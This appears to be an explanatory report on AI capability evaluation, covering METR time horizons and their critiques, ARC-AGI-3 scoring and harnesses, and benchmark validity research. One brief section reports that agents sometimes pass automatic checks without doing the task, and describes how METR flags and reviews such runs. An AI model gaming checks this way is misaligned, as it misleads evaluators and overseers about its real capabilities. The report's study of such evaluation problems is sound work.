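METR first estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but few were long enough to test the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take (METR, 2026).

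Time-horizon estimates became less certain as models came close to saturating the task suite. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

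METR published results on a new set of harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold if the doubling time is seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

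The 27-hour figure applies to work with a clear test of success. The update also includes work that a program can't mark, and the results there were weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

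### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for models, then compared it with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

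One possible reason is the time people spend getting started. METR reviewed recordings of its contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. This time lengthens the task without making it harder for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures, though some differences were small enough to be chance. It mainly changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, it predicted nearly the same success rates as the ordinary method. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the pattern may not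 hold for much longer tasks, where difficulty could flatten out again or rise steeply.

Another objection is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task of some length. Its chance might rise to 97% on an easier task and fall to 35% on one that is harder by the same amount. These average 66%, so the model's true 80% horizon must be shorter. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the correction is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also allows for differences in difficulty, and a tenfold error is hard to reconcile with the close agreement they found for the strongest models.

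### How reliable are the human times?

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exact, even when it comes from a handful of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
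- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that defeats some people probably takes longer than the successful times suggest.
- An error in all the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

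A task's measured length also depends on which people are timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin also cites METR's own comparison on problems from its codebase, in which the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A five-hour task might take such an engineer between 17 minutes and an hour.

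METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for an experienced employee, which is why it compares them with a new employee's. Its main defence is that the trend in horizons matters more than their absolute length. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, which is about two years if the doubling time is seven months and one year if it is 3.6 months.

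Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length. Suppose the reported horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If specialists would do the 1-hour tasks twice as fast as METR's contractors and the 16-hour tasks eight times as fast, the horizon for specialists rises only from 30 minutes to 2 hours. That is two doublings, so the true doubling time is twice the reported one. ErnestScribbler's result doesn't rule out this bias, or an opposite one that would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The data needed to check whether it did aren't public.

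A fixed 50% threshold does not account for the fact that people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Nobody has shown that one definition is correct. The human-relative horizon depends on how often METR's contractors failed or gave up, whereas the 50% horizon tracks only the model.

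### Are the tasks like real work?

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and they rarely involve other people or a situation that changes by itself. METR rates its tasks on sixteen such "messiness" factors. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8.

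Models did worse on the messier tasks. In the 2025 study, none succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The models in that study are long out of date, but in METR's later work, agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Some recent evidence comes from real jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about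 12 minutes.

The size of this gap is uncertain because METR didn't measure the 26.7-hour horizon. Naam relies on a reconstruction from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and errors in the conversion could account for part of the gap. The direction of the gap is more convincing, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. A 27-hour horizon on well-defined tasks is therefore no reason to expect a model to complete half of all 27-hour office assignments.

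### The scaffold and the environment

A poor scaffold can make an agent fail at work it could otherwise do. If the scaffold cuts off a long error message, the model may never get the line that explains the fault. If the scaffold has no tool for searching files, the model has to read them one by one.

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs discussed earlier, changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the largest single influence on these scores, especially for weaker models. A published score measures the model and scaffold together, so a company that uses the same model in different software may get a different result.

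Testers can give every model the same simple scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare, or use a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to ability. These adjustments can gradually fit the scaffold to the test, so METR keeps the practice tasks separate from the tasks it scores.

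The environment, the computer system in which the agent works, can fail during a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 334 problems scores 70.0% if the tester excludes the 23 missing problems but 66.8% if the tester counts them as failures, so readers need to know which method was used.

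### Time and money

A METR evaluation has about a thousand runs, each with a limit on tokens and time. METR checks afterwards whether the token limit was too low. In theory the runs take a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review the results, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Creating the tasks is expensive. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

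Timing people becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. METR's contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, so four attempts at a 30-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses, and some of those attempts would fail. As a result, there are few long tasks and their lengths are often estimated, even though these tasks now matter most for measuring leading models precisely.

### Passing the check without doing the task

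Agents sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. There are few ways to do this on a multiple-choice question, but many when an agent can edit files and run commands, and a faulty environment may add others. Automatic scoring would count such a run as a success, which makes the model look capable of work it hasn't done.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores if necessary. The outcome depends partly on their judgement, because an unexpected shortcut may be a clever solution or a way to avoid doing the task.

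### Static and long-horizon tests compared

| | Static benchmark | Long-horizon task evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester holds fixed | The questions, the answer key and usually the prompt template | The instructions, starting files, tools and limits on time and text. After the first action, each model's situation depends on what it has done. |
| What the tester scores | Each answer separately | The finished work, usually as a pass or fail. METR converts the results into a length of human time. |
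| What the model can do about a mistake | Correct it in its working before it answers | Notice the consequences and repair it, or build on it and make things worse |
| What can go wrong | Wrong answer keys, leaked questions, lucky guesses, and correct answers in a form the grader rejects | Unsuitable scaffolds, broken environments, budgets that run out, work that passes the check without doing the task, and too few long tasks with reliable human times |

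## How tests with hidden rules measure differently

Even the longest tasks in METR's suite come with complete instructions, whereas a hidden-rule test leaves out the rules, the goal or both.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic example of a hidden-rule test in 1960. He told people that 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and they announced the rule when they felt sure of it.

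In Wason's task, a typical person guesses that the hidden rule is "even numbers that go up by two", tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, gets a yes both times and announces the guess. The guess is wrong, because the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. More proposals like 8-10-12 would never expose the mistake, since they fit both rules. Proposing 1-2-3 would expose it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. Most of Wason's participants announced at least one wrong rule.

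If Wason had stated the rule and asked whether 3-7-9 fits it, people would only have had to compare three numbers. Because he hid it, they had to choose informative cases and give up a guess when a result contradicted it. A static benchmark can't test how well a solver chooses cases, because its designer has already decided what information goes into the prompt. It also can't show how much evidence a solver needs. In Wason's task, someone who finds the rule after four proposals has learned more from each one than someone who takes forty.

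### From example grids to games without instructions

The best-known hidden-rule tests for AI are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to remove every shape except the largest. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't recall the answer from another puzzle.

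The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the series in its launch report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models that answer without reasoning first have always done poorly on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first models to make real progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used rules that take several steps. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

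ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test whether a solver can form a hypothesis, but the designers choose all the examples, so the solver can't see what would happen to a different grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, lets the solver try things and see the results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since the series began.

In ARC-AGI-3 the model plays small turn-based games. Each turn it receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the actions may include up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

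The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, because a model could use its existing knowledge of them. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far. The designers aimed for random play to solve each level after the tutorial at most once in 10,000 tries.

### A maze with guards

One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player doesn't know this, because the game has no descriptive name and the first screen shows only coloured cells.

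ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played the benchmark in a setup where the model could write and run programs. Astra first worked out how to move around and wrote a program called maze_solver.py to find routes. Guards could block a route, so Astra worked out the rules of combat and put them in a second program. Patrols moved between turns, so it wrote a third program to predict where they would be.

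Astra also wrote sync_state.py, which compared its predictions with what happened. If Astra expected a patrol in one cell and it turned up in another, at least one of Astra's rules was wrong, just as proposing 1-2-3 could expose a wrong guess in Wason's experiment. Nine of the 13 people who tested tu93 completed all nine levels.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 gives more points to a model that needs fewer actions, because a model that tries everything may win without having learned much. Its measure, relative human action efficiency, compares the model with people who played the same game for the first time. For each completed level,

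level score S = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. (With an even number of people, h is the higher of the two middle counts.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and running code don't add to a.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with n levels,

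game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

A level the model doesn't complete scores zero. The game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so efficiency on early levels can't make up for failing to complete a later one. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The formula printed in the launch report limits h ÷ a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.

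An invented model might get these results on a six-level game:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (1.44 without the limit) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 80 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.51 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 45.3%. The model completed levels worth 15/21 of the weight, or 71.4%, so the second limit does not change this score.

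Squaring heavily penalises wasted moves. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. A model that matches people on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. These models have very different weaknesses, but a reader would need the results for each level to tell them apart. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since finishing it then would earn only 4%.

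### Human testers and private games

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Nobody could play a game twice, so the results reflect learning rather than practice. About ten people tried each candidate, and ARC Prize kept only games in which at least two people completed every level.

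The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tabulates 342 plays of the public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder than the public ones.

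The 25 public games serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are only semi-private, because ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models on the developers' servers. The last 55 are for a contest in which entries run without internet access. The private games mostly use different rules from the public ones, to limit the benefit of practising on the public set. To show that a high score on the public games alone means little, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

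### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%. A model that completed only the tutorial level of every six-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 4.8%. The early models therefore mostly failed even the tutorial levels or wasted moves on them.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
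|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize published both results for GPT-6 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Its 70.3% is from ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the 79% is from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

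Much smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran a compressed open model on one graphics card and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tested its guesses with short runs of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable programs in files, which it could consult when the earlier part of the game no longer fitted in the model's input. The winning entry scored 72.56% in the final results, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

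### Which setup measures the model?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because the two setups carry over different information between turns. The standard setup keeps only the notes that the model writes. In the game s5i5, for example, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The setup discards the reasoning behind the plan, which the model writes out of sight before it replies. The adapted setup keeps this hidden reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation so that the model can still use them.

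OpenAI had made the case for these features in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, on which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
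|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did far better with its memory intact and reasoning effort set to none than with maximum effort in the standard setup. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%.

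ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and because a truly general AI ought to manage with it. The foundation also had reason to distrust special setups, since a high score may reflect the work of the people who designed the setup for particular games. A team at Duke University built one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

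This second argument is weak against the adapted setup, which contains no advice about games. Keeping earlier reasoning is useful for almost any long task, and customers can use the same features. The human testers could also remember why they had made a move. The standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes, because the software discards the model's earlier reasoning. This puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a greater disadvantage, even though every model uses the same interface.

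But adapted setups differ between developers, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is sensible as long as readers only compare scores from the same setup. Constantin describes a widely shared comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the first score came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.7 points. The semi-private set has only 55 games, so chance could account for some of that lead.

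More elaborate software can raise scores further. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check it against everything that had happened so far, and reached about 99% on the public games. Their figure is somewhat generous because they used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and because the public games are the easy ones.

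### Testing what a model has learned

In ARC-AGI-3, efficient play counts as evidence that a model has learned the rules, which it never has to state, though a player can sometimes win without understanding the whole game. AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), separates learning from testing. The solver first explores a small grid world freely, without a goal or score. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a sequence, reach a goal it didn't know about while exploring, or notice when the world's rules have changed.

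These tasks depend on knowing how the world works in general, so someone who learned only one route to a goal would do badly. The benchmark has 43 environments and 129 tasks. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading models of the time, and giving the models more computation helped in only some environments. Those results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but the design would still detect a solver that succeeds through a lucky shortcut.

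### Do these tests measure general learning ability?

ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and treats ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of it. This is reasonable because the model can't know a new game's rules in advance, so it has to learn them during the test, and the number of actions it takes reflects how much experience it needed. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra surpassed the human baseline by this measure, using fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

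The strongest reason for doubt is that practice on similar games can raise scores here, as it can on static benchmarks. ARC Prize believes models had trained on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the series' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

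ARC-AGI-3's private games have unfamiliar rules, which makes memorised solutions useless, but they share a format with the public ones. A model could learn from practice to press each key once, watch for a counter and look for matching shapes. That is a real skill, but it may help more with this kind of game than with learning in general. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise from under 1% to 79% came from such practice.

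The human baseline is also less reliable than the exact scores make it seem. It excludes everyone who failed to complete a level, so it is stricter than a typical person's performance. On hard levels it may come from very few people. Only two testers completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the slower of the two, and that one person's moves determine a fifth of the game's score. Other features make the baseline easier to beat. Testers earned their bonus for completing games, however many moves they took. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level instead of the median, and no level could score above 100%. Changing both rules raised scores by only about half a point, but models scored close to zero at the time, and the choice of scoring rules matters much more for a claim that a model has overtaken people.

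Counting only actions also leaves out the computation a model does before each one, so a model that considers thousands of possibilities per move can look like a fast learner. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard setup cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Presentation affects the result too. People see each frame as a picture, while a model gets it as 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize argues that the format isn't what holds models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly solved the tr87 variant in the same format once it had Duke's software. This shows that the format was no barrier in that game, but it may still have made others harder. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a change in memory alone can affect performance. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a game's rules, though a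 high score is hard to explain unless it can.

The games are also narrow. ARC Prize notes that their rules never change, that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that every game has a definite goal. Someone learning a new job has to cope with colleagues who disagree, results that arrive months later and goals that nobody has settled. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra's ability to build models of unfamiliar games impressive, but considers its robustness unknown and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation next.

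## Whether scores reflect the named ability and predict other performance

Suppose model A scores 88% on GPQA Diamond and model B scores 74%, and someone concludes that A is better at reasoning. Even if the questions are sound and the gap is too large to be chance, that conclusion depends on a link between answering these questions and reasoning in general. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a trait directly, and they developed several standards of validity for judging such a link.

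| Kind of validity | What it requires | Applied to the claim that A reasons better than B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover all the important parts of the ability. | GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry. It has no items on planning a project or judging whether a witness is reliable. |
| Construct | The score reflects the named ability and not something else. | A might know more chemistry than B, or be better at ruling out weak options, without reasoning better. |
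| Criterion | The score goes with an independent outcome that matters. | If scientists rated research plans from both models without knowing which was which, they should prefer A's. |
| External | The result holds for other items and settings. | A should still lead on new questions from other experts, and without answer options. |

Predictive validity is how well scores predict an outcome measured after the test. Construct validity is whether scores reflect the named ability, and researchers check it by looking at correlations with other tests. A reasoning score should correlate strongly with other reasoning tests and less strongly with tests of other abilities, such as recall of dates.

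A claim about a model can have good external validity and still be wrong about which ability the scores reflect. Model A might lead on every new set of science questions because it knows more science, rather than because it has more of the ability the benchmark is named for.

Content validity can directly affect a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of questions in a benchmark and measured how far each model's accuracy moved. Accuracy varied over an average range of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and the largest range was over 7. Individual pairs of models could swap places even when the overall leaderboard stayed broadly the same.

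### How designers justify their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

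One expert coded each paper by answering 21 questions about the ability it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its evidence. Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, so the percentages are approximate.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
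| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. For example, people understand "harmlessness" in many ways. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Many designers also chose items by convenience, using whatever data was easy to get. This was the only method in 12.3% of papers and part of the method in another 27.0%, although the paper that reports these figures elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total. Convenience can narrow a test without anyone noticing. For example, people who write exams that forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on such an exam is poor evidence that it can handle larger numbers.

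Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
- Control for other skills the task requires, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain the limits of any data reused from earlier tests.
- Check for contamination, and keep some items back.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests.
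- Study the errors that models make.
- Argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its designers defined the task clearly and wrote new questions, but a problem may require reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of these caused the error. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

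The review measures how well designers argued for their benchmarks, not how valid the benchmarks are. A test that never defines the ability it measures might still predict how well a model does useful work. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including many on current leaderboards.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

A statistical model might be able to estimate an ability from many benchmarks even if each one measures it unreliably. Kearns (2025) tried this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

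Social scientists would normally use a latent factor model, which explains scores as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Kearns objects that this ignores model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the analysis may produce a "general ability" that mostly reflects size. Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict scores from size or from a compressed summary of other scores, but leave out measurement error.

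Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + individual deviation

adjusted score = sum of (loading × ability) + measurement error

A loading is how strongly a subtask depends on an ability, and w is how strongly that ability depends on size. The adjustment allows for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow. Apart from a shift and a rescaling for each subtask, it is

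adjusted score = log((score − c) ÷ (1 − score))

where c is the score expected from guessing. On a subtask with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of 75% becomes log(0.25 ÷ 0.25) = 0 and a score of 90% becomes log(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.39.

An ordinary factor model of the raw scores found one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. Kearns concludes that this ability was a proxy for model size. In the structured model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and reasoning over many steps.

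Kearns's own results make this doubtful. A factor model with the adjusted scores but without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment, rather than the information about size, therefore broke up the dominant ability. After he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between subtask scores also fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of equal size, those that did well on one subtask still tended to do well on others, perhaps because they had better training data.

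Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating each language model's abilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of results on the missing subtask to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the compressed summary and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model had a lower error than the summary on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask produced about 70% of the gap in the averages. Its advantage over size alone was much clearer, with a lower error on all 19. Scores on some puzzles therefore help predict scores on others beyond what size predicts. However, all 19 subtasks are multiple-choice, and Kearns acknowledges that they are contrived compared with real work.

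### Rankings that carry over and scores that don't

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that people have expected the wrong thing from benchmarks. An accuracy of 85% on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models often does. Hardt considers this ranking the main scientific product of a benchmark.

The best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict other performance comes from image classification. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on a new ImageNet test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

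That experiment used models already trained on ImageNet and a test set designed to resemble the old one. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it while matching its size of 1,000 categories with 1,000 training images each. It shares no categories with ImageNet. ImageNet's designers paid people to check the labels, whereas software chose ImageNot's images from a web collection by their captions, so many of ImageNot's labels are wrong.

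Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine neural network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new dataset, ImageNot. They fixed the budget for adjusting training settings in advance so that they couldn't keep tuning a network until it reached its expected rank. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The nine networks ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the best scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on each.

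This is strong evidence for the external validity of the ranking, but only for designs that researchers can retrain under the same conditions. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against treating it as evidence that benchmarks measure a model's capabilities. They also cite an earlier study in which rankings didn't fully carry over to some smaller and older image datasets.

A benchmark can also rank models dependably without its scores reflecting the ability it names. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that the ImageNet contest accepted an answer if the expected label was among a model's five guesses. Given a picture of a dog sitting on a street, a model could guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the answer could still count as wrong. Rankings were largely the same under other scoring rules, but the percentage is a poor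 measure of how often a model recognises what is in a picture.

### Whether this holds for language models

Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same text, so their rankings may partly reflect differences in how much each was trained on the test task, a problem described earlier.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked how well rankings carry over in these conditions. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's τ:

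τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put 76% of pairs of models in the same order and 24% in opposite orders. Benchmarks on the same subject didn't agree much more closely. The two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of 0.55.

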